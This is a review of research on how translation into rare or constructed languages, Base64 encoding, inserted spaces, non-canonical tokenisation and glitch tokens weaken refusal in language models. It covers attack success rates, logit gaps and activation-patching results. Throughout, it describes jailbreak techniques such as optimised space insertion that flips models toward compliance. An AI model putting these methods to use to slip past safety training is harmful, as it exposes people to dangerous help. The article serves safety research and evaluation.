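# Constructed languages, token fragmentation and language-model safety training: what the evidence shows

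## Refusal, tokens and disguised requests

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The companies that build them also train them to refuse requests for harmful help, mostly using ordinary text, much of it English. It is therefore unclear how models respond when a harmful request is written in a rare natural language, in a constructed language (one with deliberately invented vocabulary and grammar, such as Esperanto), or in English with its words broken up. The response may depend partly on the tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces, called tokens, that the model processes. The tokeniser often keeps a familiar word whole but splits an unfamiliar or misspelt one into several tokens, which may fail to trigger the refusal that the whole word would have triggered.

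Breaking up words measurably weakens refusal in small open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The evidence that constructed languages do the same is thin. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) gives the clearest result on broken words. It tested five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests each, using a program to insert spaces into the words. For 80 to 100% of the requests that a model would otherwise have refused, the model scored a complying first word such as "Sure" above a refusing one such as "Sorry" once the spaces were added.

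The replies were less harmful than that range suggests. Li and colleagues had another model grade 167 of them, from four of the five models, and it rated 18% as fully harmful and 30% as partly harmful. The rest no longer opened with a refusal, but no harmful content followed. The program chose its insertions for their effect on refusal, so the figures measure what a deliberate search can achieve against small models. They do not give the rate for stray typing errors, or for the large commercial models that most people use.

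### Safety training and refusal

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and picks up languages, facts and odd notations. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions and keep to the developer's rules. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It can consist of examples pairing a request that breaks the rules with the reply the model should give, as Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues explain in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025). They compare the procedure to adding security to a computer system after it is built. The finished model can act on many more kinds of input than the fine-tuning examples can cover.

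A refusal is a reply that declines to give what the request asked for, but real replies fall along a scale. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts them into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges the four categories into two for its statistics. Replies in the middle of the scale are not rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model from September 2026, describes replies that declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, and it counted many of these replies as failures.

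Disguised requests add another difficulty because a model may be unable to read them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) defined a refusal for its human raters as a response that does not provide the requested information. By this definition, "I don't recognise this language" is a refusal, although it is not evidence about safety training.

### Attack success rate and the plain-English baseline

Researchers turn these judgements into an attack success rate (ASR). *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful prompts that a model answers with unsafe compliance. The grader that classifies the answers may be a keyword rule, another model or a person. ASR is paired with over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless.

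The number of tries matters too, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how much. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 0.01 and K at 392, the number of replies per request in one published study, the chance of at least one success is 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, and sampled 50 replies to each at a highly random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study, which used a different grader, had reported 31% for single replies from the same model. Comparing the best of 50 disguised attempts with one plain attempt will therefore show an effect even if the disguise does nothing.

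A fair test also measures the attack success rate (ASR) of the same requests in plain English, on the same model and with the same number of tries. Subtracting this baseline from the ASR of the encoded requests gives the encoding effect, the change due to the form of the request alone. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both rates for eight open models, using 200 English requests and versions of them in 59 other languages.

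| Model | ASR in English (%) | ASR in translation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | +13.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | +4.5 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | +1.9 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | −7.7 |

Llama answered 5.3% of the harmful requests in translation but more than twice that share in English, so the 5.3% doesn't show that the change of language weakened its refusals. The comparison is close but not exact, because the translated versions also swap key phrases for others of the same type, which may account for some of each difference.

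A high baseline can mean that the model already answers many harmful requests in plain English, or that the requests are not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which models had baselines of 31 to 52%. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the set's political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

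Claude Fable 5.1 is towards the strict end. Anthropic reports that it gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests when developers accessed the model directly, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions add safety guidance. It refused 0% and 0.34% of harmless requests in those two settings. These figures are averages over seven languages, not an English baseline, but they show that a strict model gives few harmful replies to undisguised requests. Such rates are partly a trait of the model. *PowerBench* (2026) notes from earlier benchmarks that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones, so it measures how refusal varies across comparable requests rather than its overall level.

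### Changing the language, the spelling or the token boundaries

Discussions of disguised requests often run together three different changes. Take the harmless sentence "Where does the cat sleep at night?"

Translating the question into Esperanto gives "Kie la kato dormas nokte?" This changes the words, the grammar and the tokens, and the model may know the new language badly. Results vary widely across natural languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested harmful requests on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance. The rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. This count includes replies that were not harmful, and the separately measured attack success rate (ASR) in Belarusian was 16%. Other tests are much smaller. *LSR* (2026), which used 14 requests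 per language, found that refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, fell from about 90% in English to about 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language.

Adding spaces inside words turns "Where does the cat sleep at night?" into "Where does the c at sl eep at ni ght?" The sentence is still English, with all its original letters, and a human reader understands it at once, but the tokeniser splits the altered words differently. Li and colleagues made this kind of change.

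The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the word "cat" and the space before it, which can be one token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at". The tokeniser always produces the same split, called the canonical tokenisation. Someone typing into a chat window cannot choose another, so an experimenter has to feed the tokens to the model directly. Changing only the split gives a cleaner test of the tokeniser's role, because everything else about the request stays the same.

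Zheng and colleagues tested three open models on 20 benchmarks, with the ordinary test questions split into tokens at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. The models seem to read such input as misspelt text. Versions that had only been pre-trained replied with garbled spelling, while versions with later training answered fluently. The tasks were harmless, so they tested understanding and did not directly test refusal. The result may not hold equally everywhere, because *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that robustness depends on the language.

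The distinction limits what a translation experiment can prove about tokenisers. If a model refuses far less often in Tajik, fragmented tokens may be responsible, but so may the scarcity of Tajik in its training. The experiment can't separate these causes because translation changes both at once.

### Mismatched generalisation

The standard explanation for these failures comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who proposed in *Jailbroken* two reasons why safety training can be circumvented. The first is a conflict of objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalisation, is the one relevant to disguised requests. Pre-training covers more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model learns to handle kinds of input on which it was not trained to refuse. A disguised request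 can succeed this way only if the model still understands it and the model's refusal does not carry over to the new form.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety testing. They labelled each outcome by hand as refused, answered on topic, or unclear, and did not score answers for accuracy. GPT-4 answered one of the unaltered requests (3%) and Claude answered none. When the requests were encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%.

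GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the harmful requests in Base64, the same as its baseline, but this doesn't show that it was the safest of the three models. 91% of its outcomes were unclear, and it could not handle a harmless request in Base64 either. It failed the first condition, understanding the request, so the result doesn't show whether it would have refused. Wei and colleagues argued from this that larger models' new abilities could bring new weaknesses. GPT-4's 34% should be discounted somewhat, because that test also had the model encode its answer. When only the request was in Base64, the rate was 9%, or three requests compared with one at baseline.

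The claim about safety data was an inference in 2023, because outsiders could not inspect the data OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Li and colleagues have since scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately broken-up requests. This supports the claim, though the private datasets may differ from the public ones.

Safety training can also affect languages absent from its data. Neuwinger and colleagues gave open models further safety training in many languages and found that attack success fell nearly as much in the languages they had left out as in those they had included. Ivanova's figures suggest that the amount of transfer varies by language, with well over half of refusal's strength surviving in Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, and very little in Tajik. Mismatched generalisation is therefore most useful as a pair of conditions to check for each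 model and each form of request, and does not predict that every unfamiliar form will work.

### From the tokeniser to the comparison

A disguised request goes through several steps before it is counted in a paper's results, and a fault at any step can change the final percentage. The tokeniser splits the request, usually with byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens from frequent letter sequences. A refusal signal may or may not form inside the model. The model interprets the request, correctly or incorrectly, and writes an answer. A grader labels the answer, and the researcher compares the total with the plain-English baseline.

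Refusal rates do not show why a disguised request gets past a model's safety training. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, points out that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A disguise might hide the harm from the model, or the model might recognise the harm but still fail to refuse. The first problem calls for more or better safety data, and the second for a repair to the step between recognition and refusal.

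A model can appear safe because it misunderstands a harmful request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models with access to outside tools replied to harmful requests when they did not call a tool. Only about a fifth of these replies from Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, were refusals. In roughly three quarters, the model misunderstood the request or said it could not read the language. Counting only harmful answers would make these replies look like caution.

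Graders can also err in the other direction. A model often just decodes or repeats an encoded request, and *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which tests encoded requests on models that also read images, warns that a grader can mistake the repetition of a harmful request for an answer. This mistake makes ASR too high, and the same mistake with harmless requests makes measured over-refusal too low. Subtracting the plain-English baseline does not remove the error, because models seldom repeat plain requests.

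## How byte-pair encoding splits unfamiliar text

Most current language models split text with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for translation software in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation software typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a separate dictionary for other words. BPE builds rare words out of smaller pieces, so a limited vocabulary can cover words that never appeared in training.

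### A worked example

A developer first runs BPE on a body of text to learn a list of merges, which the tokeniser then applies to everything the model reads. For example, a toy corpus might contain "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The algorithm splits every word into single letters, which gives a starting vocabulary of ten. It then counts each pair of neighbouring symbols across the corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again.

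| Merge | New token | Times the pair appears | Words containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| e + s | es | 9 | newest, widest |
| es + t | est | 9 | newest, widest |
| l + o | lo | 7 | low, lower |
| lo + w | low | 7 | low, lower |

Two of these choices break a tie, at the start between e + s and s + t, and later between l + o and o + w. Each tie goes to whichever pair comes first in the corpus. Sennrich and colleagues' code also adds an end-of-word symbol to every word, which would change the third merge. The developer decides how many merges to learn. Each merge adds one token, so the toy vocabulary now has 14.

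To split a new word, the tokeniser starts from the word's letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" is not in the corpus, but the first two merges join its last three letters into "est" and the next two join its first three into "low", leaving two tokens. The invented word "tolwen" contains the pairs "to", "ol", "lw", "we" and "en". None of these pairs is among the learned merges, so the word stays as six single letters.

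A word's own frequency matters less here than the frequency of its parts. "Newest" is the most common word in the corpus, but after four merges it takes four tokens (n, e, w, est), twice as many as "lowest". Three more merges would make it a single token.

### Measuring fragmentation

Researchers measure fragmentation as tokens per word, which rises as words break up, or as characters per token, which falls.

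| Text | Tokens | Tokens per word | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| tolwen | 6 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Both words together | 8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| The toy corpus (16 words) | 47 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Neither measure is directly comparable across languages. Tokens per word depends on what counts as a word. Finnish often uses one word where English uses several, and Chinese puts no spaces between words. Characters per token depends on the script, because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

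One way to avoid this is to compare each language's usual split with its maximum, in which every character is a token. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* does this with a collection of translated sentences. In nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, the tokeniser of the open model Qwen3-8B splits ordinary text almost character by character, much as the toy tokeniser splits "tolwen".

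### What "out of vocabulary" means

The toy tokeniser cannot handle the word "cat" because its vocabulary has no "c" or "a". A byte-level tokeniser avoids this problem by starting from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter and two to four for characters in most other scripts. If the vocabulary includes every byte that UTF-8 uses, the tokeniser can fall back on bytes for text in any language or spelling.

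Configuration errors can leave a tokeniser without a token for some bytes. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined the tokenisers of many open models and found that the one for StarCoder2, a coding model, lacked a byte that UTF-8 can use. It replaced that byte with the end-of-text marker. Such omissions are rare, and this byte hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing.

A reported "out-of-vocabulary" share must therefore refer to something other than text the tokeniser cannot encode, and the figure can vary greatly with the definition. Sennrich and colleagues counted words absent from the training text and found 1,168 among the 44,085 words in their German test set, or 2.6%. Another definition counts every word that lacks its own token, which puts 11 of the 16 words in the toy corpus out of vocabulary even though the tokeniser learned from those words. For an invented language,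 the share may be close to 100% under either definition while the tokeniser encodes every word without loss.

### One text, many tokenisations

Because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, each text has only one canonical tokenisation, but the vocabulary permits others. In the toy example, "low" can be one token, "lo" and "w", or three letters, and "est" can be one token, "es" and "t", or three letters. No token spans both parts of "lowest", so the word has 3 × 3 = 9 tokenisations.

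The same count works for any text. Let N(i) be the number of ways to split the first i characters, with N(0) = 1. Then

N(i) = the sum of N(j) over every position j from which a single token reaches i

For "lowest", the number of possible splits, N, is 1, 2, 3, 3, 6 and 9 after each successive letter. The final 9 consists of six splits that end with the token "t" and three that end with the token "est".

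The number of possible tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text because each stretch multiplies the options for the rest. Ten copies of "lowest", separated by spaces, have 9 to the power of 10 tokenisations, about 3.5 billion. A word of n letters has at most 2 to the power of n − 1 tokenisations, because each of the n − 1 gaps between letters can either be split or not. For "lowest" the maximum is 32, but most of the pieces are not in the vocabulary.

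"Tolwen" is already split into single letters, so it has only one tokenisation. Real languages can come close to this. *Language Models are not Equally Robust* left the nine most fragmented languages out of its main comparison because there was little left to re-split. Experiments that change only the split therefore work best on text that the tokeniser handles well, and provide the least evidence about the most fragmented languages.

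### Why unfamiliar text breaks up

The list of merges reflects which letter sequences were common in the tokeniser's training text. A language that was rare in that text has few merges, however many people speak it. Bengali, for example, has well over 200 million speakers, but Qwen3-8B's tokeniser splits it almost into individual characters.

Misspellings fragment because they interrupt a sequence the tokeniser would otherwise have merged. Swapping two letters of "lowest" to make "lowset" raises the count from two tokens to four ("low", "s", "e", "t"). A space inside a word has a similar effect. BPE does not merge across spaces, so "lo west" becomes "lo", "w" and "est".

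How much an invented word fragments depends on how unusual its letter sequences are. "Lowlow" and "tolwen" are both invented, but "lowlow" takes only two tokens. A constructed language that reuses common English syllables should therefore fragment less than one with unusual letter combinations, even if both are equally new to the model.

### Whether the meaning survives

A high token count does not show that a model has lost the meaning of a word. Sennrich and colleagues looked at 100 rare German words and found that most could be translated from their parts. The words included 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with regular prefixes or suffixes. On rare words in English-to-German translation, their two BPE systems scored 40.9% and 41.8% on a measure of word accuracy, against 36.8% for a system that looked up unknown words in a dictionary. On words that had never appeared in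 training, the dictionary system did better, scoring 36.8% against 29.3% and 33.6% for the BPE systems.

Modern chat models tolerate far more splitting than that. When Zheng and colleagues fed models English questions one character at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. The extra splitting helped on some tasks. For example, Llama's accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%.

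Their arithmetic test changes where a number is split while keeping the number of tokens the same. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so a ten-digit number becomes groups of 3, 3, 3 and 1. Grouping from the right gives 1, 3, 3 and 3, which matches how people place commas in large numbers. Both splits have four tokens, but accuracy on ten-digit sums and subtractions was 36.5% with grouping from the left and 70.2% with grouping from the right. Tokens per word and characters per token would be the same for both inputs.

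English is a favourable case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust* repeated the exercise in 27 languages with six sets of test questions and measured how much of its normal score each model lost.

| Model | Loss with random splits (%) | Loss with single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

When the text was split further, performance fell more in languages that the tokeniser already fragments more, though scarce training data may again be part of the reason. Training on varied splits of English text alone also made the models more robust in other languages, which suggests that some of the damage is reversible. That training taught them nothing new about those languages, so part of the problem must have been the unfamiliar splits.

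### Glitch tokens

Some strings cause trouble because the tokeniser keeps them whole. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that the model handles abnormally, often because the token rarely appeared in its training data. Rumbelow and Watkins described the problem in early 2023 after finding tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. Many of these tokens made GPT-3's replies vary between runs at a setting that should always give the same reply.

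After the four merges, every "es" in the toy corpus has become part of "est", every "lo" part of "low", and every l, o, s and t part of a longer token. A model trained on this corpus would therefore never see six of the 14 tokens in its vocabulary, and three of those six appear in "tolwen". In a real corpus, single letters turn up often enough for the model to learn them, but longer leftovers may not. Land and Bartolo give the example of "TheNitrome", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that is a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan".

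The risk grows when the tokeniser and the model learn from different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens among 999 suspects in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on other data, had 200 among 999. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser was trained on the same dataset as the model, had 10 among 993. A single document can be enough to create such a token. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2 to one file of word-game solutions, which included Swiss German dialect words. The LessWrong post *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* reports finding the sources of all but two of the GPT-2 glitch tokens that an earlier list had left unexplained.

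Estimates of how common glitch tokens are depend on the test. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, showed signs of little or no training. They then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%, and confirmed a token if the model gave it a probability below 1%. This typically picked out 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token. They flagged 12 to 20% of tokens because the model failed at least one of these tasks. This larger figure includes tokens that a model can repeat but cannot spell or count the characters of, so a flagged token is not necessarily unknown to the model.

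The documented symptoms range from harmless to disruptive. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o often replaced such a token with another word and then could not tell the two apart, or fell into repetition. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal ones, and records one case in which an older OpenAI model answered with an obscene insult. Tang and colleagues give an example in which a model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts, but answered correctly when the name had a space in the middle. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

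In that example, the model understood only the version with more tokens. Tang and colleagues tested this more widely by deleting the merges that formed glitch tokens, which forced the tokeniser to use smaller pieces. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8 27B. It also made 10% and 6% of the normal tokens fail, respectively, partly because some common words depend on the same merges. For instance, the tokeniser has to form the glitch token "rastructure" before it can form the single token "infrastructure". Choosing a replacement split for each glitch token separately, and leaving all other tokens alone, repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average across the ten models and broke no normal tokens.

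### Glitch tokens and unsafe answers

Two studies by overlapping teams link glitch tokens to unsafe answers. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report an average unsafe rate of 96.36% across the models they evaluated. The rate fell to 2.87% after they edited the glitch tokens' embeddings.

The later test in *GlitchPatch* produced much lower rates. Tang and colleagues gave each of three models 1,000 harmful requests. Every request contained a glitch token drawn at random from those they had flagged. An OpenAI model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of two human annotators on 93 of 100 samples. Tang and colleagues then changed how the glitch tokens were split without changing the text.

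| Model | Unsafe answers, usual split (%) | Unsafe answers, new split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3 | 4.1 |

The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. Each model received the same text both times, so the difference comes from the tokens. This is good evidence that how text is split can affect safety. It is weaker evidence that glitch tokens reduce refusal below its normal level, because the test did not include the same requests without a glitch token as a plain-English baseline, and it counted unsafe answers rather than refusals.

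Glitch tokens are also unlikely to explain the effects of invented words or added spaces. Those changes usually break text into short tokens that appear often in the training data, whereas a glitch token is typically a long string that the tokeniser keeps whole.

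## What broken-up words do to a model's refusal

Few requests contain a glitch token, but anyone can break up a word with a space or a misspelling. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens refusal because safety training links refusal to the tokens of certain words, such as the name of a drug or a weapon. A space in the middle of the name replaces those tokens with smaller, unfamiliar ones. If they are right, this is mismatched generalisation, because the model can still work out what the request means but has not learned to refuse the new tokens.

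Adding a space to a word changes its visible spelling as well as its tokens, which makes it hard to tell whether the tokens are responsible for a change in refusal. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) separated the two in *Adversarial Tokenization* by keeping the text the same and changing only how it was split into tokens.

### The logit gap

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Li and colleagues compare the scores of ten possible first words of a reply. Six of them usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and four usually open an answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The logit gap is

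highest score of a refusing first token − highest score of a complying first token

If "Sorry" scores 14, "Sure" scores 5 and the other eight words score lower than 5, the gap is 9. Probability rises exponentially with score, so the model is e^9, or about 8,100, times as likely to begin with "Sorry" as with "Sure". A positive gap favours refusal, and a negative one compliance.

The measure is quick because it needs neither a full reply nor a grader, but ten words cannot classify every opening correctly. "I" is on the list of refusal words, but "I can help with that" also starts with "I". A reply that starts with "Title:" or "It seems" fits neither list.

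Li and colleagues therefore compared the gap with what four models went on to write in response to 100 harmful requests. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the larger gap 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 98% for Llama 3.1 8B, 91% for Qwen 3 4B, 80% for Mistral 7B and only 66% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They also cite a 2025 study as independent validation, but Li and Liu wrote both studies.

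### What added spaces did to five models

A program added spaces to 50 harmful requests for each model, choosing each space for its effect on the gap. On Qwen 3 4B, eight spaces lowered the gap for one request from 23 to −5. The table shows how often the gap went from positive to negative, and how many of the resulting replies were harmful. Li and colleagues did not report graded replies for Qwen 2.5 7B.

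| Model | Plain requests not refused (%) | Gap flipped by spaces (%) | Replies partly or fully harmful (%) | Replies fully harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 80 | 56 | 26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.0 | 84 | – | – |
| Qwen 3 4B | 10.5 | 86 | 29 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 92 | 65 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.5 | 100 | 39 | 12 |

Li and colleagues describe 48% of the 167 graded replies as genuinely harmful, but 50 of these 80 replies were partial answers with significant caveats. The grading model also read only the first 300 characters of each reply, roughly 50 words, so it could have missed harmful details later in the reply or given too much weight to a promising start.

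The plain requests in the table are only a rough baseline for the harmful replies, because they come from a larger set of 200 and their percentage counts every reply that was not a refusal, harmful or not. The effect on Llama is still hard to dismiss, because the model refused 90% of the plain requests but gave harmful or partly harmful replies to 22 of the 39 requests whose gap had flipped.

Mistral's 65% is less impressive because the model failed to refuse almost half of the plain requests, even though its gap was positive for all 50 requests in the spacing experiment. Many of its 30 harmful replies might have appeared without any added spaces.

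### Whether splitting the words is the cause

Li and colleagues ran several more tests of whether fragmentation was responsible. In one, they altered a single word in each of 200 requests, either a word that carried the harmful meaning or a neutral one, and made up to 200 attempts per request. They also included a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B. A keyword rule counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

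| Model | Harmful word, 1 try (%) | Neutral word, 1 try (%) | Harmful word, 200 tries (%) | Neutral word, 200 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 40.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 1.8 | 47.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.1 | 1.9 | 30.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 6.7 | 2.8 | 34.1 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.9 | 6.3 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 11.4 | 74.3 | 58.1 |

After 200 tries, altering the harmful word beat altering a neutral one by 16 to 28 percentage points on all six models. When another model judged whether the answers were harmful, the advantage held on four models, disappeared on Mistral 7B and reversed slightly on Qwen 2.5 72B.

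Refusal depends heavily on the harmful word, for two possible reasons. The word's tokens may have changed, as Li and colleagues propose, or the word may have become hard to recognise. A model that cannot tell what a request is about often does not refuse it, and the keyword rule counts a confused reply as a success.

Changing a request's tokens is not enough by itself to move the gap much. Li and colleagues replaced one letter at a time in about 50 requests for each of four models, about 520,000 replacements in all. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13 to 25% moved the gap by more than 1. Those that did were mostly in the words that carried the harmful meaning.

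They also added special characters that changed the token sequence without splitting the harmful words. On Qwen 3 4B, the only model in this test, eight such changes moved the gap by an average of 0.48 in either direction, compared with 1.07 for added spaces. These shifts change the relative odds of the two openings by factors of about 1.6 and 2.9. The larger effect of splitting words supports the theory, but changes that left the harmful words whole still had nearly half as much effect. Both shifts are small next to the average gaps of 9 to 16 that Li and colleagues measured for plain requests on three other models.

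Most of the refusal signal evidently comes from training that follows pre-training. To test whether the signal depends on safety training, or whether unfamiliar tokens weaken any response a model has learned, Li and colleagues measured the gap in versions of three models that had only been pre-trained. It averaged 1.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6 for Mistral 7B, compared with 13.6, 15.7 and 9.0 respectively in the finished models. However, they used only plain requests, so the comparison doesn't show how the pre-trained versions would respond to broken-up words.

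Another part of the theory is that safety training leaves out broken-up requests. Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 public examples and found none, but their scanner is less reliable for lightly altered text. In a check on artificial examples, it caught every request with ten added spaces, 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. The lack of broken-up examples is probably not the whole explanation either, since adding them to the training data made some models refuse far more harmless requests as well.

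Finally, the models have to understand the broken-up words. Li and colleagues had five models complete a sentence saying what each of 20 such words referred to. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 60% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B 45%, Mistral 7B 40%, Qwen 3 4B 35% and Gemma 3 4B 30%. Four of the five models missed more than half the words, though Li and colleagues call the results substantial comprehension. A full request gives more context than a single word, so the models probably understood more in the main experiment. Some of the flipped gaps may still reflect confusion. In one published example, Qwen 3 4B replied that the request was unclear and did not recognise its harmful purpose.

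### Where in the model refusal fails

The models in this study have 28 to 36 layers, each of which adds to an internal representation of the text. Li and colleagues estimated how much each layer contributes to the logit gap. Most layers pushed towards compliance, while a few in roughly the last 30% pushed harder towards refusal. On Qwen 3 4B, layer 35 of 36 outweighed all the layers that pushed towards compliance combined. The estimates account for only 65 to 87% of the gap because they treat each layer's contribution as separate, although the layers also interact.

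This locates the refusal signal in a plain request. Li and colleagues used activation patching to find where broken-up words disturb that signal. They ran the model on a broken-up request, replaced its internal state after one layer with the state from the plain version, and measured how much this closed the gap between the two versions. The table gives the layer where the replacement closed the gap most in each model.

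| Model | Layers in model | Most effective layer | Gap restored (%), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | 19 | 38 ± 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 30 ± 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 34 | over 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 23 ± 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 9 | 20 ± 18 |

Each figure comes from only 20 requests, and the error bars are wide. Mistral's true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38%, and Qwen 3's anywhere from 17 to 59%. Gemma's raw estimate was about 250%, which Li and colleagues attribute to interactions between layers.

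Gemma is the only model whose most effective layer for patching is in the last 30% of layers, where the paper's abstract says patching locates the disrupted signal. In the other four models, the most effective layer is between 28% and 68% of the way through. In a second patching run, on up to ten requests per model, patches in the first eight layers restored 84 to 105% of the gap on average, while patches in layers 25 to 28 restored only 4 to 21%. Both results are hard to reconcile with damage confined to the late layers. They fit better with a disturbance that begins earlier and prevents the late layers from producing their usual refusal.

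The models do not simply ignore the broken-up harmful words. Li and colleagues measured attention to those words in the late layers, meaning how strongly those layers drew on them. It fell by 11 to 29% on the Qwen and Gemma models and rose by 9 to 18% on Llama and Mistral, but the gap collapsed on all five models.

Li and colleagues also sort the models into two groups. In the Qwen and Gemma models, patching a single layer restored a fairly large part of the gap, while in Llama and Mistral the damage seemed more spread out. They note that the groups match the type of tokeniser. Their table lists Llama 3.1 and Mistral under Google's SentencePiece tokeniser package, and the Qwen models under OpenAI's tiktoken package.

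The label for Llama 3.1 is probably wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe both its tokeniser and Qwen 2.5's as byte-based BPE, and say that Llama 3.1's first divides the text with a pattern-matching rule, which is how tiktoken works. If Llama 3.1 belongs with the Qwen models, both groups contain the same type of tokeniser, so tokeniser type cannot explain the difference between them. Li and colleagues present the grouping only as a description of five models, because they could not separate the tokeniser's effect from the effects of differences in training.

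### Chosen spaces and random changes

Spaces chosen for their effect on the gap worked far better than random ones. On Qwen 3 4B, chosen spaces flipped the gap for 86% of requests, while random spaces did so for 29%, with 20 random versions of each request. Li and colleagues say this is because many random spaces fall where one token already ends and another begins, so they split nothing new. That would fit their theory, but a search that directly lowers the gap would beat random choice even if the weakness had some other cause.

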